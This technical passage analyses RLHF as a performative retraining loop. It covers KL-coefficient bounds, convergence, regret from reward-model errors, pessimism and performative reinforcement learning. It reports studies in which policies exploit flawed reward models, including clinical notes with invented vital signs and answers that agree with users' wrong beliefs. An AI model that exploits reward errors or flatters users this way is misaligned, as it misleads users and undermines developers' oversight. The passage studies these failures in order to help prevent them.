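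As the coin example suggested, being close to the optimum is weak evidence that a reward model is good. The model can lower its performative risk by producing a policy that mixes excellent responses with terrible ones, because people's choices between those are easy to predict.

### A floor on the KL coefficient

The sensitivity of an RLHF loop depends on how strongly the trained policy reacts to the reward model. For the exact KL-penalised optimum, the closed form gives a bound. Suppose a refit changes every score by at most $\delta$. Let $g(y)$ be the change for response $y$, and introduce it gradually by using the scores $r + sg$ while $s$ goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating the closed form gives

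$$\frac{d\pi_s(y)}{ds} = \frac{\pi_s(y)}{\beta}\Big(g(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[g]\Big)$$

A response gains probability only while its score rises by more than the policy's average. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses, and it equals half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Since $g$ stays between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, its average absolute deviation from its mean is at most $\delta$. Therefore

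$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_r, \pi_{r+g}) \le \frac{\delta}{2\beta}$$

We can get a convergence condition from this for a reward model that is linear in its parameters, $r_\phi(x,y) = \phi\cdot h(x,y)$, with feature vectors $h$ of length at most 1. We fit the model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus the penalty $\tfrac{m}{2}\|\phi\|^2$. A change of size $d$ in $\phi$ changes every score by at most $d$, so it moves the policy by at most $d/(2\beta)$. Each comparison contains two responses, so the distribution of comparisons moves by at most $d/\beta$.

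The earth mover's distance in step 4 of the proof would require a distance between texts, but total variation works there too. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss on one pair has length at most 2. The function in step 4 therefore stays between $-2\|b-a\|$ and $2\|b-a\|$, apart from a penalty term that is the same on both distributions and cancels. Its average can change by at most $4\|b-a\|$ times the total variation distance. The other steps go through as before and give

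$$\|G(\phi)-G(\phi')\| \le \frac{4}{m\beta}\,\|\phi-\phi'\|$$

The loop is therefore guaranteed to converge if $\beta > 4/m$. The limit on sensitivity is now a lower bound on the KL coefficient, and a stronger penalty on the reward model reduces that bound.

This guarantee covers only training that changes the policy slightly. The penalty keeps the length of the fitted $\phi$ below $2/m$, so no score exceeds $2/m$ in absolute value. If $\beta$ exceeds $4/m$, every score divided by $\beta$ lies between −½ and ½, and policy training can't change the probability of any response by more than a factor of $e$, about 2.7. A more careful proof could improve the constants, but developers use RLHF to make much larger changes.

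### Is the map in real RLHF ε-sensitive?

If policy training returned the exact optimum and the reward model's scores changed at a bounded rate with its parameters, the policy would also change at a bounded rate for any positive $\beta$. The distribution map would therefore be $\varepsilon$-sensitive in total variation.

The rate can be very large, though. Wolf and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, which makes $1/(2\beta)$ equal to 5,000. If two responses are equally likely, raising the score of one by 0.0001 and lowering the other's by the same amount makes the first 88% likely. Once scores change by 0.0002, the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative, since total variation never exceeds 1. In the linear example above, the convergence guarantee would require a penalty of $m > 40{,}000$.

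But PPO doesn't return the exact optimum. At this $\beta$, scoring 1 higher than another response multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10{,}000}$, so the exact optimum would almost always produce the top-scoring response to each prompt. Wolf and colleagues ran PPO for 6,000 steps per round with a learning rate of 0.000001, which probably stops well short of that. Stopping early may make the real policy less sensitive than the closed form suggests. Random variation between training runs has the opposite effect, since the same reward model can lead to noticeably different policies. The $\delta/(2\beta)$ bound covers neither effect, so it can't establish how sensitive the map is in a real pipeline.

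### A loop that converges, alternates or diverges

A toy example of the retraining loop shows what the KL coefficient does when the reward model is misspecified. Each response is a number $y$ with true utility $-(y-2)^2/2$, so the best response is 2. The reference policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model is a straight line with slope $w$, so it can favour larger or smaller numbers but cannot represent a peak at 2. To keep the algebra short, the developer fits the line by least squares to the true utilities of the policy's responses instead of to comparisons.

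Training against slope $w$ from the reference gives a normal policy with mean $w/\beta$ and variance 1. The best-fitting line on that policy's responses has a slope equal to the average slope of the true utility there, which is 2 minus the policy's mean. Each round therefore replaces $w$ with

$$w' = 2 - \frac{w}{\beta}$$

| Refits so far | w, β = 2 | w, β = 1 | w, β = 0.5 | Policy mean, β = 0.5 |
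|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Stable value | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by $1/\beta$, so the loop converges only if $\beta$ is above 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, it diverges even though every reward model is the best possible line for its own data. The first reward model assigns higher reward to larger numbers, which is correct near 0, but training then takes the policy to a mean of 4, well past the best response. The next assigns higher reward to smaller numbers, which is correct near 4, and training overshoots by even more in the other direction.

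At every β, the stable point $w = 2\beta/(1+\beta)$ gives the policy a mean of $2/(1+\beta)$. Training on the true utility with the same KL penalty gives a normal policy with the same mean. The stable line is wrong about most numbers, but its average slope is right on the responses that its policy produces. The only lasting error is in the policy's spread. Its variance stays at 1, while the policy trained on the true utility has a variance of $\beta/(1+\beta)$, or 0.67 at β = 2.

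At β = 0.5, refitting moves away from a stable point that would serve the developer well. Damping can make the loop converge. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) analyses one form of damping, a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\phi-\phi_{\text{prev}}\|^2$ on moving away from the previous model. In the toy loop with λ = 1, this penalty puts the new slope halfway between the old slope and the undamped refit. At β = 0.5, the slopes are then 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, converging to 0.67. Pooling old data with new data also damps the swings.

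Damping works here because the loop overshoots. It wouldn't help in the example with an outcome of $1+\varepsilon\phi$ and $\varepsilon$ above 1, because each refit there moves the model further in the same direction and damping only slows that movement.

### Limited data and poor fixed points

The analysis so far assumes unlimited data in each round. Perdomo and colleagues extend their theorem to finite samples under the stricter condition $\varepsilon < m/(2L)$. The number of samples per round that their proof uses to get within a distance $\rho$ of the stable point grows like $(1/(\varepsilon\rho))^k$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in a data point. If each data point is a text embedding with several hundred dimensions, no developer could collect that many samples.

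Kabra and Patel study a simpler case that they can solve exactly. The data are a single number with variance $s^2$, and their mean moves by $\mu$ for each unit change in the model, with $\mu$ below 1 in size. The developer estimates the mean from $N$ fresh samples per round. After many rounds, the expected squared distance from the stable point settles at

$$\frac{s^2}{N(1-\mu^2)}$$

If $N$ stays constant, the loop never settles completely. Feedback amplifies the noise because each round's error shifts the next round's data. The squared error is 1.3 times as large as when estimating a fixed mean from $N$ samples if μ = 0.5, and 5.3 times as large if μ = 0.9.

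Kabra and Patel prove that either of two changes removes the remaining error in the long run. The developer can collect more samples each round, where even logarithmic growth is enough, or keep $N$ constant and increase the penalty λ in proportion to the round number. The second option can be extremely slow, because the formulas in their proof imply that the initial error shrinks like $t^{-(1-\mu)}$ after $t$ rounds. At μ = 0.9, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. A remedy that needs thousands of rounds isn't practical for RLHF, where each round involves new human labels and a new training run.

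They also show that a loop with unlimited data can converge to a poor model. When the model shifts only the mean of the data, the stable point and the performative optimum coincide under squared error. Now suppose the standard deviation also grows by $\tau$ per unit increase in the model. Refitting still converges to the same point as before, because under squared error it only tracks the mean. But the stable point's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by a fraction

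$$\frac{\tau^2}{(1-\mu)^2}$$

When τ = μ = 0.5, the risk at the fixed point is twice the minimum. The optimal model is less accurate about the mean but produces less spread, and refitting doesn't find this tradeoff because it treats the current data as fixed. A penalty on the size of the model can move the fixed point to the optimum, but the ideal strength of the penalty depends on quantities such as τ and μ, which the developer would have to estimate.

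The toy loop has a related problem with the spread, since its linear reward can't reward the policy for narrowing the distribution. This lowers true utility, whereas Kabra and Patel measure prediction loss.

### Conditions that neural networks can meet

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters, which excludes most neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead requires strong convexity in the predictions, which squared error satisfies for any network. It also treats two networks with different parameters but identical predictions as the same model, which suits RLHF because policy training uses only the reward model's scores.

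In exchange, they need a stricter kind of sensitivity. They measure the shift in the data by the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in probability density, and require it to be at most $\varepsilon$ times the average squared difference in predictions. Two further constants appear. The loss gradient with respect to the prediction has size at most $M$. The constant $C$ limits how much smaller the average squared difference between two models can look on the induced data than on the original data. If the model class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, each refit multiplies the distance between models by at most

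$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{m}$$

where $m$ now measures strong convexity in the prediction. Retraining converges if this factor is below 1.

The stricter measure is necessary. Mofakhami and colleagues construct a loop that meets all the other conditions, and meets the sensitivity condition when it is measured by earth mover's distance, yet alternates between two models forever, however small the sensitivity. All its data lie at a single point that moves with the model. The χ² divergence between two such distributions at different points is infinite, so the new condition excludes the example.

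The networks of one fixed architecture don't form a convex class, because representing the average of two networks' predictions may require a larger network. For this case, Mofakhami and colleagues prove the weaker result that, with squared error and a factor below ½, retraining gets close to a stable point but may not reach it. The remaining distance is proportional to the network's worst approximation error. Their conference version claimed full convergence without requiring a convex class, so an erratum refers readers to this corrected theorem.

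They tested the theory on credit data, using a small network with six hidden units. In the simulation, a rejected applicant's easily changed features, such as the number of open credit lines, were replaced with those of another applicant chosen at random. The probability of rejection was the model's predicted risk plus a constant. A larger constant left less room for predictions to vary, which weakened the feedback. The theorem guarantees near-convergence for constants above 0.67, and the runs at 0.7 and 0.9 behaved as predicted.

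The exact KL-penalised policy can satisfy the χ² condition, because every response the reference policy can give keeps a positive probability. But the constants grow very quickly as β falls. If scores span a range $R$, policy training can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times rarer than under the reference, and $C$ can be that large even before counting both responses in a pair. With $R = 1$, this factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. The result for networks also assumes squared error, so it doesn't cover a neural reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

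## Why a reward model can be accurate on its own data and still train a bad policy

A reward model that has stopped changing can still train a bad policy. The simplest reason is that the policy never produces the responses that would reveal the reward model's errors.

### A good response that never comes up

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 3. The developer first fits the reward model to an old data set that contains only A and B. The model scores both correctly but extrapolates a score of −2 for C.

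With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.2, the trained policy gives A 99.3% of the time and C about 3 times in 10 million. Its average true reward is 0.99, worse than the reference policy's 1.33. Training on the true reward with the same β would have produced an average of almost exactly 3.

The reward model now predicts its own comparisons about as well as any model could, because nearly all of them involve only A and B. C appears in about one pair in 1.6 million, so a developer who collects 100,000 comparisons per round would wait about 16 rounds for the first pair that includes it. One label among 100,000 would hardly change a neural network. If each refit starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same kind of data, the reward model will probably extrapolate to C the same way each time.

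C still has a positive probability, so unlimited data would correct its score, and this reward model is not strictly a stable point. But the error on C adds only about 0.0000014 to the expected loss, far too little for a validation set of realistic size to detect, so in practice the loop stays at this reward model.

Softer optimisation would expose the error because more pairs would include C, about one in 230 at β = 0.5 and about one in 14 at β = 1.

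Underrating a response is usually less serious than this. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed how reward errors affect training with policy gradient methods such as PPO. If a response's score is below the policy's initial average, training generally moves probability away from it, so the exact score hardly matters. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, because it stops the policy from getting stuck on it. They make an exception for the response with the highest true reward, which is C in the example.

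They also prove that errors on initially improbable responses have a negligible effect, but their bound requires the probability to be exponentially small in the length of training. Their analysis covers a single run, while a loop that continues from the previous policy trains for much longer in total.

Correcting C's score might not be enough to make the policy produce C again. In the simplest model of policy gradient training, each response has its own log-weight, which grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. If we ignore the KL penalty and use the true rewards, C's log-weight initially grows about 900,000 times faster when training starts from the uniform reference than when it starts from the trained policy. A developer who fixes the reward model would therefore also need to restart the policy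 from the reference.

Policy gradient training can make the best response rare even when the reward is correct. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a case where the starting policy gives a suboptimal response twice the probability of the best one. At first, the expected reward rises steadily while coverage of the best response gets exponentially worse.

Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.1, the runner-up has reward 0.9 and probability 0.2, and all other responses have reward 0. The average reward is 0.28, so under the growth rule the runner-up's log-weight grows faster than the best response's, at a rate of 0.124 compared with 0.072. A developer who stops training at this stage and samples new comparisons could miss the best response almost entirely.

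### Errors that refitting finds one at a time

Refitting can correct overrated responses more easily than underrated ones, because policy training brings overrated responses into the next data set. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) tested a single step of this process in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They started with a flawed language-model judge, labelled a few outputs with the true score, used those labels to correct the judge, and then trained a policy against it. They scored outputs individually, so the problem of pairs with two identical answers didn't arise.

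In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors talking to patients. The judge, which scored the notes for completeness, overrated those with invented vital signs. A stronger model rewrote the judge's scoring rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. Severe fabrications appeared in 29 of 192 notes from the final policy when those eight came from the untrained policy, but in 1 of 192 when they came from a policy trained against the uncorrected judge. The true scores came from another language model, not physicians.

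A second experiment restricted the policy to two answers per question, one correct and one that the user wrongly believed. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. Before optimisation, the policy chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge at β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the unoptimised policy's answers reduced the rate only to 33.5%, while the same number of labels on the optimised policy's answers reduced it to 4.8%.

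Both results support collecting data from the latest policy, but a simulation in the same paper shows that this can leave some errors uncorrected. In the simulation, the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. The optimised policy concentrated on the most overrated one, so labels on its outputs corrected only that error. Taking half the labelled outputs from the untrained policy did no better.

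Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which draws outputs from the optimised policy but keeps the rarer ones more often. In the simulation, 64 labels chosen this way removed most of the loss. In the clinical task, envelope sampling did about as well as ordinary sampling from the optimised policy, with 4 severe fabrications in 192 notes.

Repeated retraining would give more chances to correct errors, because once the largest error is corrected, the policy can shift to exploiting the next. Four errors might take four rounds, but a reward model with hundreds of separate errors would still have most of them after the handful of rounds a developer can run.

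### Why low performative risk is the wrong target

Choosing between reward models by their performative risk, which is each model's loss on the comparisons it induces, can favour a worse policy. A case with two responses shows why.

People prefer A to B 70% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that A's true reward is 0.85 higher. The reference policy is uniform, β is 0.2, and both responses in each pair come from the trained policy. If the reward model assigns a gap of $g$, the policy gives A with probability $a = \sigma(g/\beta) = \sigma(5g)$. The two responses differ with probability $2a(1-a)$. When they are identical, the label is a coin flip and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The performative risk is therefore

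$$\log 2 - 2a(1-a)\Big[\log 2 + 0.7\log\sigma(g) + 0.3\log\sigma(-g)\Big]$$

The square bracket is the amount by which the model beats a coin flip on the pairs that differ.

| Reward gap | Policy gives A | Pairs that differ | Loss on those pairs | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.27 (lowest risk) | 79% | 33% | 0.648 | 0.678 |
| 0.85 (true) | 98.6% | 2.8% | 0.611 | 0.691 |

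The true gap gives the best predictions on pairs whose answers differ, but the policy trained with it rarely produces such pairs. A gap of 0.27 is less accurate on those pairs, since it predicts that people choose A only 57% of the time. Its risk is nevertheless lower because its policy gives the worse answer 21% of the time, which produces more pairs that the model can predict better than chance.

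Dropping identical pairs would solve the problem here. The problem can recur with more responses, because people's choices are easier to predict when some responses are good and others are terrible. If people find A and B equally good but choose A over a terrible response C 99% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.693 on comparisons of A with B and 0.056 on comparisons of A with C.

Plain refitting avoids this problem and finds the true gap if it has enough comparisons. The problem arises with methods that aim for the performative optimum, such as the penalty on model size that Kabra and Patel use. In this example, adding a penalty of about $0.08\,g^2$ to the loss makes refitting settle at a gap of 0.27, and the share of the better answer falls from 98.6% to 79%. The performative optimum is a sensible goal for a forecaster who wants accurate forecasts, but an RLHF developer wants good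 responses.

### A small average error can allow a large regret

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that developers should judge a reward model by the value of the policy it produces, and not only by its prediction error on the reference policy's data. These two measures can differ by any amount, so a reward model with low error on that data can still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy's true reward is far below that of the best policy.

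In an extreme version of the earlier example of a rare, overrated response, one bad response with true reward 0 makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, and every other response has reward 1. If the reward model scores the bad response 2 and everything else correctly, its average error is $2p$, but a policy that always gives the top-scoring response has a regret of 1 for any $p > 0$.

A bound on the largest error limits regret. If no score is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the top-scoring response has a true reward at most $2\epsilon$ below that of the best response. The factor of 2 arises because the best response's score can be $\epsilon$ too low while the chosen one's is $\epsilon$ too high. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which studies reward models for AI agents, includes this bound.

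If every response has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ in the data, an average error of $e$ means the largest error is at most $e/p_{\min}$. This bound is too loose to be useful when some responses are very rare. For example, if responses are 256 tokens long, with two equally likely choices at each token, $p_{\min}$ is about 1 in $10^{77}$.

More data doesn't help if the extra comparisons are of the wrong kind. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this using an example with four responses. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, two of which matter, with weights of −1 and 0.1.

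| Response | Features present | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | −0.9 |
| 2 | first | −1 |
| 3 | neither | 0 |
| 4 | second | 0.1 |

Of $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. The person has a 27% chance of picking response 2 in that one comparison, although its true reward is 1 lower than that of response 3. If they do, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight. A policy that maximises the learned reward then chooses response 1 or 2, whose true reward is at least 1 lower than that of response 4. The expected regret is at least 0.1 however large $n$ is, even though the reward model is well-specified.

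Almost all of the data concern only the second feature, so the average prediction error shrinks as $n$ grows. But the proof depends on having only one comparison of the other kind. If such comparisons were a fixed share of the data, maximum likelihood would learn both weights.

### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, we can write the regret exactly. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true reward of a policy minus its KL penalty, and let $e = r - r_\phi$ be the reward model's error for one prompt. Let $\pi^{(t)}$ be the policy trained on $r_\phi + t\,e$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, it moves from the policy $\pi_\phi$ that the developer gets to the policy $\pi^{(1)}$ that training on the true reward would give. Then

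$$J(\pi^{(1)}) - J(\pi_\phi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^{(t)}}(e)\,dt$$

Only the variance of the error matters, because adding a constant to every score leaves the policy unchanged. The formula measures that variance on responses from the policies between the two endpoints. The reward model's data may contain few of those responses.

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of responses in the data, and let $C$ be the largest ratio $\pi^{(t)}(y)/\mu(y)$ for any response and any $t$. Moving from one distribution to the other increases the variance by a factor of at most $C$, which gives the bound that Dandapanthula and colleagues prove:

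$$J(\pi^{(1)}) - J(\pi_\phi) \le \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(e)$$

In the three-response example at the start of this section, the variance of the error on the trained policy's own responses is only 0.0000076. But response C is 3.3 million times more common under the policy trained on the true reward than under the trained policy, and the actual regret is 2.0. A developer who sees only the small variance cannot know this, because calculating the ratio requires the true reward.

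A strong KL penalty keeps the ratio small. If the data come from the reference policy and both the true and learned rewards span a range $R$, then $C$ is at most $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$, the regret is at most 1.4 times the error variance at $\beta = 1$, but the multiplier rises to about 110,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The KL penalty therefore restores a guarantee, but a weak one when the policy changes a lot.

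### Pessimism and its assumptions

Another remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the score of a response when the data say little about it. Zhu and colleagues find every set of reward weights that is plausible given the comparisons, and choose the policy whose worst-case reward over that set is highest. For a reward that is linear in known features $h$, with $d$ parameters, the regret is with high probability at most about

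$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(h(\pi^*) - v\big)\big\|$$

Here $h(\pi^*)$ is the average feature vector of the best policy, and $v$ is a fixed reference vector that the developer chooses. The matrix $\Sigma$ averages the products of the feature differences in the comparisons, so the norm is large if the best policy depends on features that rarely differ within a pair. The constant $c$ grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, because people almost always choose the better response when the reward gap is large, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on $n$, $d$ and coverage by more than a constant factor.

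In the four-response example, only one comparison links responses 1 and 2 to the others, so the rewards of 1 and 2 relative to response 3 are very uncertain. Responses 3 and 4 differ only in the second feature, whose value is estimated from many comparisons. The pessimistic policy's regret therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Pessimism doesn't help find the missing response C, which takes deliberate exploration. It would lower C's score further because C never appears in the data, and its guarantee only compares the result with policies that the data cover. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) has a similar restriction, since its trained policy is only guaranteed to do about as well as those policies in a certain class that the data cover well.

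The guarantees for pessimism also depend on assumptions about the reward model. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) points out that Zhu and colleagues' guarantee requires bounded rewards, while a neural network's scores may be unbounded. Zhu and colleagues' paper and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* also both assume a well-specified reward model in their guarantees.

Without that last assumption, unlimited data may not be enough, because the reward model that best fits comparisons of the reference policy's outputs can still be inaccurate on the trained policy's outputs. Reweighting the old comparisons can correct this, but Ackermann and colleagues note that the policy may still not be optimal.

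*Predict the Reward, Not the World* gives an example that doesn't depend on missing responses. A model predicts the outcomes of two options. Each outcome has one reward bit and ten irrelevant bits, but the model must use the same probability for all eleven bits of an option. The reward bit is 1 with probability 0.8 for the first option and 0.3 for the second. The irrelevant bits are 1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Maximum likelihood mostly fits the irrelevant bits and estimates 0.16 and 0.85, so the model always chooses the worse option. RLHF could have a similar problem if style explains more of people's choices than correctness does.

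The labels can also mislead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a multi-step task in which people's comparisons also reflect the future reward that a state leads to. Even a reward model with the lowest possible loss on these comparisons rewards reaching a useful state as if that were achieving the goal. In the paper's example, the policy that maximises the learned reward earns an average true reward of −1, while the best policy's average is positive.

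### Testing a reward model that has stopped changing

Held-out accuracy is a useful start if the test pairs come from the policy the developer is about to train. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that accuracy on standard benchmarks can be misleading when the policy's outputs differ from the benchmark's. The developer should also exclude identical pairs and compare predicted probabilities with people's choices.

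Some test pairs should come from outside the current policy. In the three-response example, 44 of every 100 pairs from the reference policy compare C with another response. The reward model gives C at most a 12% chance of winning those comparisons, but people choose it at least 88% of the time. A few dozen labelled pairs from the reference policy would therefore reveal an error that might not show up in millions from the trained policy. If the reference policy also rarely gives the best response, the developer needs responses from people or other models.

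Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model can rank every response correctly but give them nearly equal scores, in which case policy gradient training improves the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores across the policy's responses. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward model sometimes gave better results than the ground-truth reward because its scores varied more. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a developer should measure it on the policy from which the next round of training will start.

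Some ranking errors harm policy gradient training more than others, so Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy to account for how much harm each error would do. Across several datasets and model families, the adjusted measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Testing the policy itself is therefore hard to avoid. A developer can train a policy against the stable reward model and ask people to compare its responses with those of the reference policy. In the three-response example, the trained policy would win only 45% of these comparisons, counting identical answers as half a win. About 1,000 labels would be enough to show that training had made the policy worse.

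## Performative reinforcement learning and what it says about RLHF

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers models that make predictions. A policy acts, often over many steps, so it can change both the rewards and which states its actions lead to. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to policies. Its examples include recommender systems that change how people use a platform and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians behave. RLHF is much easier to analyse than the general problem because only its reward changes in response to the policy.

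### Policies that change their environment

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. A reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ times its value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. In performative reinforcement learning, the rewards $r_\pi$ and transitions $P_\pi$ depend on the deployed policy $\pi$.

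Let $V(\pi';\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi'$ in the environment that $\pi$ produces. A performatively stable policy $\pi_S$ and a performatively optimal policy $\pi_O$ satisfy

$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\pi_S), \qquad \pi_O \in \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi;\pi)$$

Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. The reward for $b$ is higher whenever $\theta>0$, so the only stable policy always chooses $b$ and receives an average reward of $\tfrac12$ per step. A policy that chooses $a$ a quarter of the time averages $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$, because choosing $a$ occasionally raises the reward for $b$.

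The theory describes a policy by its occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives back the policy. The expected reward is then simply $\sum d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Averaging two optimal policies may not give an optimal policy, but averaging two optimal occupancy measures always gives another optimal one. Mandal and colleagues use this property to prove that a stable occupancy measure exists whenever the environment changes at a bounded rate:

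$$\|r_d-r_{d'}\|\le\varepsilon_r\|d-d'\|, \qquad \|P_d-P_{d'}\|\le\varepsilon_p\|d-d'\|$$

### Why the proof uses the dual problem

To show that retraining reaches a stable point, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty with weight $\lambda$. In round $t$, the learner observes rewards $r_t$ and transitions $P_t$ and picks the occupancy measure, with no negative entries, that makes

$$d\cdot r_t-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|^2$$

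as large as possible. The first term is the expected reward. Let $n(s)$ be the total of $d(s,a)$ over all actions. For every state $s'$, the choice must also satisfy

$$n(s')=\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. The constraint balances visits to a state against arrivals in it. The penalty makes the solution unique and limits how far it moves when the rewards change.

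The earlier proof for prediction compared two refitted models and relied on each being available as an alternative to the other. That step fails here because the constraint contains $P_t$, so an occupancy measure that was possible in one round may be impossible in the next.

Mandal and colleagues therefore switch to the dual problem. They move the constraints into the objective, with one multiplier for each state, and minimise over the multipliers. Since the multipliers can take any value, the set over which the learner optimises no longer changes between rounds. The dual objective is strongly convex, but when the multipliers are large, a change in $P_t$ can have an arbitrarily large effect on it, so they prove that the optimal multipliers are bounded. They then show that each round shrinks differences between the multipliers, and translate this back into a result about occupancy measures.

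With $|S|$ states, the resulting theorem guarantees convergence to the stable point of the penalised problem if

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,|S|^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5|S|\,\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

The loop gets within $\delta$ of the stable point after at most $\frac{2}{1-\mu}\ln\frac{2}{\delta(1-\gamma)}$ rounds, where $\mu$ is the right-hand side divided by $\lambda$.

### How much regularisation the theorem needs

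If both sensitivities equal $\varepsilon$, the threshold grows like $\varepsilon|S|^{2.5}/(1-\gamma)^4$. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the threshold is about 30,000 without the constants and 2 million with them, for rewards of at most 1.

Even with $\lambda = 30{,}000$, the rewards barely affect the solution, which is why the learner converges. Completing the square in the objective shows that the solution is the feasible occupancy measure closest to $r_t/\lambda$. With four actions, replacing rewards of zero with the actual rewards moves that solution by at most 0.0002, while the average entry of $d$ is 0.25.

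Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the result is from being stable without the penalty. For the best choice of $\lambda$, the shortfall is at most of order $|S|^{3/2}(\varepsilon_r+|S|\varepsilon_p)/(1-\gamma)^6$. In the same example, this is about 3.5 million, although no policy can earn more than 10. They expect a more careful analysis to improve these bounds.

The simulations suggest that retraining can converge with far less regularisation. One agent steered an actor across a grid, and other agents could override its moves at a penalty. These other agents responded to the first agent's policy through a softmax, whose sharpness controlled how abruptly they reacted. With $\lambda=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, retraining failed to converge at a sharpness of 200 but converged when the responses were smoother. At a sharpness of 10, it converged only when $\lambda$ was large enough,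 and larger values sped up convergence. When the learner estimated the environment from sampled trajectories, it ended up in a region around the stable point that shrank with more trajectories.

### Extensions of the framework

Real environments often take time to adjust to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models each environment as depending on the previous one as well as on the policy. The learner can retrain every round, or deploy one policy for several rounds and retrain once the environment has had time to settle. The paper's new method also waits, but it trains on samples from all those deployments and gives later ones more weight. This saves more samples when each environment depends more strongly on the previous one. With five deployments per retraining, the paper's formula implies that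 the method needs about 25% as many samples per deployment as plain waiting if that dependence is 0.9, but about 80% if it is 0.2. In RLHF, pooling comparisons creates a similar dependence on the past. But old comparisons don't go out of date in the same way, as long as people judge a given pair as they did before.

The original bound grows with the number of states, which makes it useless for large problems. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in $D$ known features, and its bound on $\lambda$ doesn't contain the number of states. With fixed transitions, the bound reduces to $\lambda>25\varepsilon_\theta/(8\sqrt\kappa)$, where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the sensitivity of the reward weights. The constant $\kappa$ has to be positive, so any two different occupancy measures must have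 different total features. If the policy can reach every state, the possible occupancy measures form a set with $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, and distinguishing them all takes at least that many features. For 1,000 prompts with 10 possible responses each, $D$ would have to be at least 9,000, so the number of features required still grows with the number of states.

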